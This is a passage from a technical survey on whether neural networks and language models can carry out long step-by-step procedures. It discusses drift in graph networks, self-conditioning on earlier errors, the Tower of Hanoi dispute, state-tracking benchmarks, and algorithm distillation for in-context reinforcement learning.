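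Changing the training data worked best across both designs. Adding 2,000 dense graphs of at most seven hops, no deeper than the original ones, also removed the floods from the GRU network. Adding sparse graphs up to 26 hops deep was less effective, as one network still flooded and accuracy on the dense, shallow graphs remained poor. The original data therefore mainly lacked density, even though the failure appeared only with depth.

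### Overthinking in recurrent networks

A similar decline was already known in networks that solve harder problems by running for more iterations. Bansal and colleagues (2022) used the term "overthinking" for the drop in accuracy when a network runs for longer than it did in training. The looped puzzle solver TRM, which loses solutions it has already found, is a recent example.

Bansal and colleagues proposed two remedies. A recall connection feeds the original problem back into the network at every iteration, so the network always has access to it. A progressive loss starts training from a random point in the run and discards gradients from earlier iterations, which should make it harder for the network to rely on a count of iterations.

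The GRU network of Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi already rereads its input at every step, which amounts to a recall connection. When they added the progressive loss, 5 of 23 seeds still flooded prematurely. A remedy aimed at counting may not work if the cause is mostly drift. Starting some training runs from random hidden vectors reduced the floods to 1 in 23, but it lowered accuracy on dense, shallow graphs by 4 to 7 percentage points.

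Buitrago Ruiz and Gu (2025) attribute failures of recurrent models on long inputs to hidden states that never occurred in training. This is a form of covariate shift inside the network, and it can occur even if every visible state resembles those in training.

### A shortcut in insertion sort

A network may also produce the right answer without using its hints. In *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) trained the standard CLRS-30 baseline on insertion sort, which builds a sorted list by moving one element at a time into place. During training, the error in the final answer fell quickly, but the error in the hints hardly changed.

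They then applied the decoder for the final answer to the hidden activations at earlier steps, using 64 lists of 16 numbers. After four steps, the decoder produced the correct order for 32 of the 64 lists. Insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for every list, so the network was evidently sorting in some other way. In this baseline, every element exchanges messages with every other, so one possible shortcut is to estimate each element's rank directly by comparing it with all the others.

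A network that sorts this way has not learned the step that insertion sort repeats, so there is no reason to expect it to work on longer lists. However, the training curves cover only 1,000 updates, while Huang and colleagues used 10,000 for the same benchmark, so longer training might have improved the hints. Being able to read the answer early also does not show what procedure produced it.

The insertion-sort network and the flooding networks went wrong in different ways. Better hint accuracy could expose or correct the insertion-sort network's shortcut, but the flooding networks already had perfect hint accuracy in training.

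### Networks with a finite set of states

Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, prevent drift by having the network replace every node's real-valued vector with one from a small fixed set after each step. This rounding removes small deviations before the next step.

They also replace ordinary attention with hard attention, in which each node receives a message only from its best-scoring neighbour. Ordinary attention becomes less focused as a graph grows. If the right candidate scores 5 higher than each of the others, it gets 91% of the weight among 16 candidates but only 8% among 1,600. Hard attention gives it all the weight in both cases.

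Edge lengths and other numbers must be handled separately, because rounding them would lose information. The network can use them to choose between neighbours that are otherwise equally important, but can change them only through a few exact operations. For Dijkstra's algorithm, it learns when to add an edge's length to a distance, but the addition itself is ordinary arithmetic.

This design makes it possible to prove that the network is correct. A network with finitely many states and messages has finitely many transitions, so researchers can check each one against the algorithm. In a simplified breadth-first search, a node is either reached or unreached, and so is the neighbour it attends to, which gives four cases. All four can occur within the first two steps on a small graph, and a network that handles them correctly is correct at any depth. Short traces can therefore determine the rule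 completely if the network's states are limited enough.

The networks were trained on graphs of up to 16 nodes and achieved perfect scores on several SALSA-CLRS algorithms, as did a single network trained on all of those algorithms. But they needed hints for every state transition, and the reference algorithm determined the number of steps. Mohsenvand notes that without hints, the method got only 79% of nodes right on breadth-first search with graphs of 64 nodes.

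Finite states alone do not guarantee correct execution. Mylonas and Spyropoulos built a discrete network for insertion sort with six possible roles for each element. They supplied the result of each comparison between neighbours and trained the network on lists of 16 numbers. With an extra training signal indicating whether the current element had reached its place, the network sorted lists of 64 and 128 numbers perfectly. Without that signal, it sorted no lists correctly, even at length 16, although it still had hints for every role and every number.

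Mohsenvand got exact results on long runs without hints by building more of the algorithm into the network. One version makes comparisons internally and reconstructs its state at every step from the original input and a set of yes-or-no bits. On the map with 63-road routes, all three networks of this type got all 250 towns right, but a fixed rule added up the road lengths for them. In depth-first search, the version that carries real numbers gave the correct answer a lead of about 15 over the strongest wrong answer at familiar depths. Deeper in the search, the lead shrank to between 4.4 and −0.6, and a negative lead means the network picks the wrong answer. The version that reconstructs its state made no errors on graphs of up to 128 nodes.

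### From three digits to 5,000

Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Differentiable Exact Learning*, obtained even longer runs with a small recurrent network that works on an unlimited grid, like a person doing arithmetic on squared paper. At each step it reads one cell, writes a symbol and moves. The training data include the expert's reads, writes and moves, but not its internal state, such as whether it is carrying a one.

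The network learned to add 5,000-digit numbers from 250 examples of decimal addition with numbers of at most three digits. It had to get every action right on ten random pairs of numbers and on all pairs with repeated digits, such as 999 + 111. The repeated-digit pairs matter because an earlier network, the Neural GPU, did well on random binary numbers a hundred times longer than its training examples but failed on long carries.

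Papazov and colleagues also extracted finite-state programs from the trained networks and proved that these programs carry out the intended algorithms at every length. The corresponding proof for the networks themselves needs additional assumptions about their numerical stability, and the experiments support those assumptions.

Longer numbers cause so little trouble because each step still involves one familiar symbol and one of a few internal states, whereas a node in a larger graph may have more neighbours than any in training. Even on a grid, short examples are not always enough. Papazov and colleagues cite a proof that, when the permitted inputs are restricted, no general method can learn every such algorithm from a reasonably small set of reasonably short traces. Some parts of an algorithm may be used only in runs too long to include in training.

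## Language models that carry out long procedures in text

The grid network of Papazov and colleagues acts on one symbol and a small internal state, whereas a language model that works in text rereads its whole history at every step, including its earlier errors. After a wrong line, the model may continue correctly from the wrong value, or it may treat the line as an example and make new errors. The text also grows with every step, so the line the model needs gets harder to find even in a run without errors.

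Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, observed the first effect almost in isolation. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, processed a ledger of 400 records, one per message. For each record, it wrote a line with the number of records so far and the sum of two integers. In 20 runs, it made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. In 20 more runs, Serval raised the count in one of the model's own lines by 10 at about step 100. Every time, the model continued counting from the wrong number and was still exactly 10 too high 20 steps later. The error stayed constant because each new line was correct given the line before it.

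The count was also easy to disturb. When Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each new record, the model lost count in all 20 runs, but its sums were not clearly worse. The model can compute a sum from the current message alone, but it gets the count from its own previous line, which comes before the block. Serval kept the blocks out of the history, so they did not accumulate.

### A task with nothing left to plan

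Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that tests execution without requiring the model to plan or to recall facts from training. The prompt provides the knowledge in a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. The user provides the plan by naming a word in every turn, and the model must look up its number, add it to the running total and report the result. If the user names "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31) and "doubt" (−64) in that order, the correct answers are 88, 57 and −7.

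Seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, answered without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, half the runs would have had no mistakes for 69 turns.

The models looked up numbers and added two given numbers almost perfectly when they did not have to keep a running total. Their accuracy declined slowly when the user supplied the numbers and they only had to keep the total, and faster when they also had to look up each number.

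Larger models lasted more turns even though the task requires no knowledge that a small model lacks, and the benefit of size showed no sign of shrinking. Sinha and colleagues did not fit a scaling law because neither model family had more than four sizes.

### When earlier errors become examples

Sinha and colleagues tested whether accuracy changes during a run by scoring each turn on whether the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Earlier errors therefore did not count against later turns. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the runs went on.

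Accuracy could fall because the history grows longer or because it contains errors. To separate these effects, the researchers replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was below its starting value even when the history had no errors, which is the effect of length. It fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect called self-conditioning.

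Larger models decline less over long histories, but they still show self-conditioning, the tendency to make more errors when the history contains errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but did worse as the share of errors increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning comes from the same ability that lets a model learn from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of wrong answers, and a larger model may be better at continuing the pattern.

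But self-conditioning does not explain why Qwen3-32B failed so early, since there are no errors to imitate before the first mistake. Those failures must come from the task itself and the growing context.

Longer runs cause some errors by making information harder to retrieve. In Serval's ledger task, the model also had to flag any record it had seen before. Its error rate at this rose from about 0.2% per step in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second. The additional errors were new records wrongly flagged as old and missed repeats from 150 or 300 steps back, which could occur only late in a run. The model did not get worse at spotting repeats from 5 or 40 steps earlier. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, average accuracy was 24 percentage points lower on arithmetic procedures that used results from up to seven steps back than on those that used only the latest result.

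A correct history can help for the same reason that a wrong one hurts. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) gave models the strategy for Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two blocks of pieces swap places along a line. When GPT-5.2 got the first of eight moves right, it usually got the rest right. The researchers sorted the attempts by outcome instead of assigning the histories, so part of this pattern may only reflect that some positions are easier. Better evidence is that GPT-5.2 solved some hard moves when it reached them in the middle of an answer, but failed on the same moves at the start of a new one.

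Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in AI agents. They read descriptions of failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. This is much weaker evidence than the experiments with injected errors, since an agent that misunderstood its task from the start would also repeat its mistakes.

### Reasoning before each answer

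Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this is because the models were trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results instead of likely continuations, and because the setup deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model approaches each turn afresh. The reasoning they inspected never referred to earlier answers. If that is typical, the models presumably recalculated the total from the words and so did not depend on the carried state.

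Gemma 3 models asked to think step by step still got worse as the researchers put more errors into the history, which here included artificial reasoning. Instructions to recheck the previous total at every turn helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used up its context sooner. Qwen3 often made mistakes in the checks.

In a different setting, deleting earlier reasoning was disastrous. Pai and Xian (2026), in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, had the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to carry four 32-bit numbers from call to call and put them in the right order. With its earlier reasoning in the context, it got the exact checksum in 21 of the 34 runs that it finished through one provider. A constant accuracy of 99.75% per call would give the same success rate. (Another 71 runs ended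 without a checksum, some of them development runs that the researchers had aborted.)

Without the earlier reasoning, success rates fell sharply. Moving the identical text from the model's reasoning channel to its visible messages did not help, and the runs usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. Missing information cannot explain these failures, since the text was still in the context. Each model probably depends on the layout used in its training. Qwen3 learned to reason without its earlier reasoning in view, whereas gpt-oss probably learned to use tools with its earlier reasoning in view. If so, changing the layout causes a covariate shift that does not result from the model's own errors.

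Reasoning also greatly extends what a model can do in a single turn. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words all at once and looked for the longest list they could total correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, no model could handle more than six words, including DeepSeek-V3, which has 670 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning version, handled over 100. The table shows the results for four other reasoning models, along with the constant step accuracy that would produce an 80% success rate at each length.

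| Model | Longest list | Implied step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.95% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.94% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.81% |

Written reasoning helps because the model can store a partial result and continue from there, instead of fitting every operation into its fixed number of layers. A network could in principle learn to add a list of numbers in parallel, so Sinha and colleagues repeated the experiment with products of 2 × 2 matrices, which should be harder to compute that way. No model could multiply even two matrices without reasoning, and reasoning again made much longer products possible.

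### What a hundredth of a percentage point is worth

The implied accuracies in the table differ by less than 0.2 percentage points, but GPT-5's list is 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro's. This follows from T = ln(s)/ln(p), which Sinha and colleagues use to argue that short tests understate progress. For a success rate of 50% and an accuracy near 1, the formula is approximately

T ≈ ln(2)/(1 − p).

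A small gain Δp in step accuracy then lengthens the run by

ΔT ≈ ln(2)/(1 − p)² · Δp.

The number of steps gained from a small increase in per-step accuracy is inversely proportional to the square of the error rate, so the same increase adds 100 times as many steps when errors are ten times rarer. Raising accuracy from 90% to 91% extends the run from 6.6 steps to 7.3, while raising it from 98% to 99% extends the run from 34 to 69. Another hundredth of a percentage point adds less than one step at 99% accuracy and about 70 steps at 99.9%.

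Each doubling of run length requires a smaller gain in per-step accuracy than the last. A model needs 98.92% accuracy for 64 steps, 99.46% for 128 and 99.73% for 256. On a test of single steps, these gains of 0.54 and 0.27 points would look like stalling progress, even though the feasible length doubles each time.

However, each doubling also requires halving the error rate, and the formula doesn't imply that each halving will be as easy as the last. Sinha and colleagues treat the formula only as an illustration, since accuracy fell during a run in their own experiments.

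### The dispute over the Tower of Hanoi

Researchers already disagreed about whether such failures were failures of reasoning. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a study by Apple researchers, tested reasoning models on puzzles of adjustable size. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which require at least 127 and 255 moves respectively. Giving the models the algorithm made little difference. As puzzles grew beyond the models' limits, the models wrote less. The researchers concluded that the models' apparent reasoning had fundamental limits.

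*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) objects that asking a model to list moves tests its output more than its reasoning. A puzzle with 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. When asked instead for a short program that prints the moves, models including Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) also points out that some of the original puzzles had no solution.

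Including unsolvable puzzles was a flaw, but it does not affect the Tower of Hanoi results, because that puzzle always has a solution. Output limits don't explain the collapse on that puzzle either. The Apple researchers replied that with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255, well within the limits. The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm. But the Tower of Hanoi is a common programming exercise, and writing a program is a different task from carrying out its steps.

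The collapse also looks more sudden than it is, because every additional disk doubles the number of moves. A model that got a constant 0.5% of moves wrong at random would solve 73% of puzzles with six disks, 28% with eight and 0.6% with ten.

In later tests, Raju and Netrapalli labelled ten disks in random order, which made memorised solutions less useful, and gave the models a simple rule for which disk to move at each step. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, and it followed their formula for accumulating errors in attention. They propose the same explanation for failures at long multiplication, which an influential 2023 study had attributed to transformers' inability to combine simple operations. Gemini 2.5 Flash, when prompted to rewrite numbers as polynomials, which labels every digit with its place, multiplied more accurately than the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did with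 an ordinary prompt. The labels should not have helped if the model had been unable to combine operations.

Some execution errors, however, are systematic rather than random. Pushkin and Abbé asked for one move at a time, each in a new prompt with the strategy and the current position. On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, o4-mini, a small OpenAI reasoning model, had an error rate of at most 8% on any move. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few of them. GPT-5.2 had similar trouble on larger boards, mostly with different moves. Each prompt contained no history, so neither the length of the history nor earlier errors can explain these failures. The models consistently misapplied a strategy that was in the prompt. This is closer to the failure the Apple researchers described, although it affects particular positions instead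 of all puzzles above a certain size.

### Long procedures and the models of 2026

Models still fail most problems that require very long reasoning. The benchmark *LongCoT* contains 2,500 problems in fields such as chemistry, mathematics and chess. Each takes tens to hundreds of thousands of tokens to solve. Frontier models can handle each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro solved 6.1%. The problems also require planning, so the scores do not measure execution alone.

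A test from November 2026 comes closer to pure execution. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) introduces StateBench, where a model reads a long series of assignments to variables and reports their final values. There are four versions:

| Version | Example | Four frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed values | x is 4 and never changes | strong |
| Overwritten values | x becomes 4, later 2 | strong |
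| Increments | x becomes x + 5 | chance level on long inputs |
| Swaps | x and y trade values | chance level on long inputs |

Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna all fell to chance level on increments and swaps at some point between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens of input.

The inputs in all four versions have the same number of variables, with assignments in the same places, so length alone cannot explain the difference. To find an overwritten value, a model only has to look up the last assignment to that variable, so earlier errors don't matter. With increments and swaps, the final values depend on a long chain of earlier updates, and one mistake can spoil the result. Only these two versions require an iterative algorithm. The increments resemble the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, on which GPT-5 had completed 2,176 steps a year earlier.

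The researchers also checked how often ordinary programs have this property. They took short Python functions from a test of code understanding and counted the steps at which a changed value could alter the output. Many had very few such steps, but another large group had very many, as in the increment and swap versions.

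## Imitating an algorithm that learns

Unlike Dijkstra's algorithm, which works the same way on every graph, a reinforcement learning algorithm improves with practice. It tries actions, receives rewards and changes its behaviour to earn more. It still applies one update rule repeatedly, but its state includes everything it has learned so far. A network that imitated such an algorithm well would get better at a new task without changing its weights. Researchers disagree about how well networks can do this.

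### Algorithm distillation

Laskin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation*, ran a reinforcement learning algorithm separately on many tasks and recorded every observation, action and reward, from the first unskilled attempts to the last. They then trained a transformer to predict the algorithm's next action from the history before it. Finally, they gave the trained transformer a new task and an empty context. As it acted, the results filled the context and informed its later choices. Once the context was full, the oldest entries dropped out.

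The training step is ordinary behavior cloning with a logarithmic loss, but the context is unusually long, spanning several episodes (attempts at the task). The source algorithm improves from one episode to the next, so to predict its actions accurately, a network must produce slightly better behavior than the context shows.

| Environment | Task | Length of an episode | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
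| Bandit | Choose among 10 slot-machine arms with unknown payouts | 100 choices | UCB |
| Dark Room | Find an invisible goal on a 9 × 9 grid | 20 steps | A3C |
| Dark Key-to-Door | Find an invisible key, then an invisible door | 50 steps | A3C |
| Watermaze | Find a hidden platform in a 3D maze, using camera images | 50 steps | DQN |

UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward so far, with a larger bonus for arms it has rarely tried, and chooses the arm with the highest total. A3C and DQN train a neural network by gradient descent. In all four environments, the agent can learn what the task is only from the rewards, so it has to explore first and use what it found later.

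The transformer learned new tasks in every environment. In the dark-room experiments, it needed a context of two to four episodes to become nearly optimal, though it improved somewhat with about one. It also needed many training tasks. Dark Key-to-Door has 6,561 combinations of key and door positions. Networks trained on 18 or fewer of them did not improve on new combinations, those trained on 37 to 151 improved a little, and the best had trained on 1,212 or more.

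For comparison, Laskin and colleagues trained the same kind of network only on episodes from sources that had finished learning, and it failed to improve in most environments. An expert goes straight to the goal, so its episodes contain no searching, but a network facing a new task has to search. Learning histories reduce this covariate shift because they contain many poor episodes, along with what the source did next. When the researchers filled the context with episodes from a mediocre policy, the network trained on learning histories improved until it was nearly optimal, while the network trained on experts stayed close to the level of that policy.

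### What the imitator takes from its source

The source performed slightly better than the imitator in the end, but the imitator reached a high level in fewer steps. One reason is that A3C ran 100 copies of the agent in parallel, while each recorded history came from a single copy. Laskin and colleagues also made the imitator learn faster by keeping only every tenth episode of a history. Each episode they kept was much better than the one before, so the network learned to improve in larger jumps.

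Imitators may also copy a source algorithm's faults. Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, chose their source algorithms partly for stability because they suspected that an imitator would reproduce sudden drops in performance. A weak source can also limit an imitator, which is how Ma, Zheng and Xiao (2026), in *Scalable In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Recurrent Algorithm Distillation*, explain why two other methods earned more reward than theirs in Dark Key-to-Door. But those two methods had extra information, since one trained on optimal actions and the other needed to know what total reward to aim for.

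Ma and colleagues also derive what an ideal imitator does:

P(a | x) = Σ P(M | x) · P(a | x, M).

Here x is the context and the sum runs over all tasks M. P(a | x, M) is the probability that the source takes action a on task M after context x. The ideal imitator infers from the context which task it is probably facing, then acts as the source would on that task.

If x contained everything the source had experienced, this formula would no longer depend on the task, because the source also chooses its actions without being told the task. But x usually contains only a few episodes. In one of Laskin and colleagues' experiments, the source trained for 2,000 episodes per task, and its weights reflected all of them. A network that sees only the last four episodes cannot reconstruct those weights, so it must find good actions some other way. In Dark Room, it could search until it receives a reward,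 then return to that spot in every later episode. This simple rule would produce a rising learning curve without anything like A3C's gradient updates.

In the bandit training data, the better arms were odd-numbered 95% of the time, but in the test they were even-numbered 95% of the time. The imitator still did nearly as well as UCB, so it had not just learned to prefer odd arms. It also found keys and doors in combinations absent from its training data. These results show that it uses feedback to work out which of many similar tasks it faces, but not whether it could learn a skill that appears in none of its training histories.

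### Networks with longer memories

A transformer compares each entry in its context with all the earlier ones, so doubling the context roughly quadruples the computation. Beaussant and Mounsif replaced the transformer with Mamba, a state-space model. In its basic form, such a model carries a hidden vector h from entry to entry:

h(k) = A · h(k−1) + B · x(k),

where x(k) is the new entry, and A and B are learned matrices. The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the history.

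They tested both networks on four simulated robots, with episodes of 50 to 200 steps. At similar sizes, Mamba earned more reward on all four tasks. Its lead was small for a reaching arm and a running "cheetah", and larger for an arm that pushes an object and a four-legged "ant". The cheetah had to discover which speed would earn rewards, and Mamba learned this only when its context spanned the whole history, thinned to every eighth episode. A shorter context worked better on the reaching task. The imitators clearly fell short of the final performance of the algorithms they imitated on every task except reaching.

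Ma and colleagues kept the transformer but gave it a compressed memory. Recent steps stay in the context in full. When the context fills up, a second transformer condenses it into a fixed number of vectors, and a learned gate mixes these with the vectors from earlier compressions.

One experiment tested this memory by interrupting a bandit task. The network chose arms 50 times, went through distracting steps with random actions and no reward, and then made 50 more choices on the original task. Training always used 50 distracting steps. A transformer with a short context lost its first 50 choices and had to explore again, while a long context or a compressed memory preserved them. When tests used 100 or 200 distracting steps, the network with compressed memory still matched UCB, but the long-context transformer did much worse.

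Compression reduced the computation per action by 58% in Dark Key-to-Door and by 93% on robot tasks. It also made training less stable, because gradients have to pass back through successive compressions. Since the compressed memory consists of hidden activations, it could drift over a long run, as in the breadth-first search networks that flooded. The bandit test provides little evidence about such drift, because it covers only one interruption and a task whose essential information is a few averages.

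In-context planning, which Jaehyeon Son and others proposed in 2025, depends less on the quality of the source. According to Ma and colleagues, this line of work trains the network to predict how the environment will respond as well as what the source will do. The network can then compare the likely results of several actions before choosing one, which could help it outperform a weak source.

### Running totals and bootstrapped values

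Some learning algorithms are easier to imitate over long runs than others. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, describe a learner by its state s(t), a decision rule G and an update rule U. The learner draws an action a(t) from G(s(t)), receives feedback x(t) and computes

s(t+1) = U(s(t), a(t), x(t)).

A transformer with fixed weights can provably follow any such learner as closely as desired for a fixed number of turns, H. The proof requires that the set of actions be finite and that the rules change smoothly with their inputs.

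The construction reserves one position in the context for each turn, to hold the learner's state at that turn. A block of layers copies the previous state, the last action and the latest feedback to that position, then computes the new state. After one block, only the first state is correct. The next block uses it to compute the second state, and so on, with the same weights in every block. A run of 100 turns therefore needs 100 of these blocks, plus one that reads off the action. The depth grows in proportion to the number of turns, H.

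Small errors can also grow exponentially from turn to turn if the learner's update rule has an amplification factor above 1. The theorem still holds, because a precise enough network can keep the total error small for any fixed H, but training may not reach that precision.

Wu and colleagues then bound how much reward the imitator can lose. They measure the difference between two policies by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the policies give to any set of actions. Suppose this distance is at most ε after every possible history. The random choices of the imitator and the source can then be matched so that, given the same history, they choose different actions with probability at most ε per turn. Over H turns, the probability that they ever differ is at most Hε. If the total reward lies between 0 and B, the expected loss is therefore at most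 BHε. For B = 1, H = 100 and ε = 0.001, this bound is 0.1. If each turn has its own reward of up to 1, B equals H and the bound becomes H²ε, the quadratic growth that Ross and Bagnell found.

Some learners don't need a network whose depth grows with the run. UCB needs only the number of times it has chosen each arm and the total reward from each. Both are sums over past turns, and attention can add up all the turns at once. Bayesian updating also works this way when observations are independent given the hypothesis, because each observation then adds an amount to the log odds between two hypotheses that doesn't depend on earlier observations. For learners like these, Wu and colleagues use at most three blocks for any fixed maximum length, although the weights may have to change with that length.

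Q-learning is different. It keeps a table Q of the future reward it expects from each action in each state. After taking action a in state s, receiving reward r and reaching state s′, it makes the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)],

where α is the learning rate and γ discounts later rewards. The new estimate uses another estimate from the same table, which is called bootstrapping. The order of experience therefore matters. Take α = 0.2, γ = 0.9 and a table of zeros, and suppose that state 1 leads to state 2, which leads to a goal with a reward of 1. If the learner first moves from state 2 to the goal, the value for state 2 rises to 0.2. A later move from state 1 to state 2 then raises the value for state 1 to 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.036. If the same two moves happen in the opposite order, the value for state 1 stays at 0. Simply adding up a contribution from each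 move cannot distinguish the two cases.

Wu and colleagues trained six-layer transformers to imitate three algorithms, then tested them on longer histories. One was a Bayesian planner that identifies a hidden target by choosing diagnostic tools. The table gives the average total variation distance from the source.

| Source | Training length | Test length | Distance at training length | Distance on longer test | Increase |
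|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | up to 16 choices | 32 choices | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
| Bayesian planner | up to 4 tool calls | 5–8 tool calls | 0.018 | 0.031 | 0.013 |
| Q-learning | up to 16 steps | 32 steps | 0.016 | 0.067 | 0.051 |

The increase was largest for Q-learning in all five training runs, which is consistent with the distinction between sums and bootstrapped values. Even so, the imitator's distance from Q-learning stayed far below the 0.49 of an untrained transformer.

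The experiment does not prove that bootstrapping caused the difference, since the three imitators also faced different environments and decision rules. Q-learning, for example, usually picks the action with the highest value, so a small error can change its choice when two values are almost equal. A cleaner test would set γ to 0, which removes bootstrapping, and keep everything else the same. Wu and colleagues also caution that they don't know how the trained networks compute their answers. Six layers closely imitated 16 steps of Q-learning, although the construction would need 16 update blocks. One likely reason is that with α = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, a value shrinks to 18% each time an update passes it to another entry, so long chains of updates have little effect.

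For the Bayesian planner, the increase is a failure of length generalization rather than compounding error. The imitator's own choices did not produce the longer histories, so its earlier mistakes cannot explain the increase.

### The case against copying open-ended learning

Sixteen or 32 steps are very few for a learning algorithm. A deep Q-network that starts from random weights can take millions of steps to learn an Atari game. Sceptics of imitation expect that a transformer given a recording of this learning would reproduce the recorded play, but would not keep improving after the recording ends, as the Q-network could.

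Sceptics accept that imitation could work in principle. An ideal imitator that could search all possible programs would eventually find the Q-network's learning algorithm. But a real transformer can only become the closest match among the computations transformers can perform, and sceptics think a large learning algorithm is far outside that set.

The source changes its weights millions of times, and later lessons build on earlier ones. From this they conclude that the only practical way to find out where such a process leads is to run it. That conclusion is too strong for some learners. In the earlier example of gradient descent on (θ − 3)²/2, a run that starts at 0 reaches 3 · (1 − 0.9^t) after t steps, so a network could compute the result of a million steps directly. No such shortcut is known for training a deep network, where each stage depends on what earlier stages have learned.

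Sceptics point out that the imitator's weights are frozen, so it would have to use its activations to reproduce the effect of every weight change the learning algorithm makes. They accept that a transformer can do this for a few updates.

Their critics reply that stored activations can play the role of weights. For every earlier token, a transformer keeps a key vector k and a value vector v in each layer, and later tokens use them through attention. In a simplified form of attention, a later token with query vector q receives

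Σ v(i) · (k(i) · q) = W · q, where W = Σ v(i) k(i)ᵀ.

W acts as a weight matrix, and each new token changes it. A long context can therefore store much new information that affects later computation.

But a token can use these stored activations only in layer order. If a 60-layer network computes a new result at one token in layer 40, later tokens can use that result only from layer 41 onward, which leaves 20 layers to build on it. Nothing passes directly from a late layer to an early one. This limits serial depth, the number of consecutive operations in a single pass through the network. A longer context adds computation in parallel but doesn't increase that number.

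A model can get past this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token produced from the last layer enters at the first layer of the next pass. A 60-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning can therefore perform up to 60,000 layers of consecutive computation. However, each token carries little information, at most about 17 bits with a vocabulary of 100,000. Written reasoning helped greatly in the running-total task of Sinha and colleagues, but that task requires only addition, which the models could already do.

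### A model that has never seen linear algebra

Sceptics doubt that written notes help with truly new ideas. They propose a thought experiment in which researchers train a language model on text that contains no linear algebra and nothing derived from it. The researchers then put several linear algebra textbooks into the model's context and ask it to solve hard problems that the books do not answer, or to develop the subject further.

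The sceptics predict that the model would fail. To understand eigenvectors, it would first have to understand matrices and matrix multiplication, and it would have to work this out again in every pass. Its notes would not help, because they would be more text about concepts its weights do not contain. A person with the same books might need months, but would learn while reading, so a sentence that made no sense in the first week would be clear later.

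One reply is that a model's notes can be better than a textbook. The model could write explanations that suit its own early layers and try others when those don't help. If a short note let later passes use an idea directly, the model would not have to derive it again from the original books. Sceptics answer that no text, however good, could make so many interdependent ideas usable within one pass. Nobody has run the experiment, so people still disagree about how much a few dozen layers can do with good notes.

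Training a model to predict human text may never teach it to write such notes, since people rarely write down everything that changes in their minds as they learn. Reinforcement learning could teach it more directly. If the reward depends on how well the model does at the end of a long task, training favours any habit that helps it learn along the way. The main objection is that this takes a lot of compute, because a single reward at the end of a long run gives little information about which notes were useful.

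Wu and colleagues trained transformers this way on a small scale, rewarding them only for the final result of the tool-choosing task and never showing them correct actions. On histories where the full Bayesian planner and a rule that looks one step ahead choose different actions, these networks matched the planner 89% of the time. Networks rewarded for immediate progress instead matched the planner 11% of the time and the one-step rule 87%. Reinforcement learning can therefore produce a good procedure for learning in context, and the choice of reward determines which procedure the network learns. But the task had only four possible answers, and training allowed at most four tool calls, so these results provide little evidence about learning new concepts.

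Some critics also question how much open-ended learning AI systems need. A model trained on most of what people have written may be able to do much research by combining ideas it has already learned.

### Is the problem imitation or the transformer?

The limit on serial depth comes from the transformer architecture, so it applies however the network was trained. A recurrent network that passes its final activations back to its first layer would not have this limit. If its hidden state were large enough, it could in principle store another network's weights and update them. It is unknown whether training would find such a solution, or whether the solution could run with a reasonable amount of compute.

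A separate problem with imitation is that the recordings can fit several explanations. If the source discovers a good strategy in episode 500 and the imitator trains on the complete history, the imitator may use that strategy within a few episodes on a new task. It may have learned only the strategy, not how to discover one, even though this looks like fast learning. A recurrent network could learn the same shortcut.

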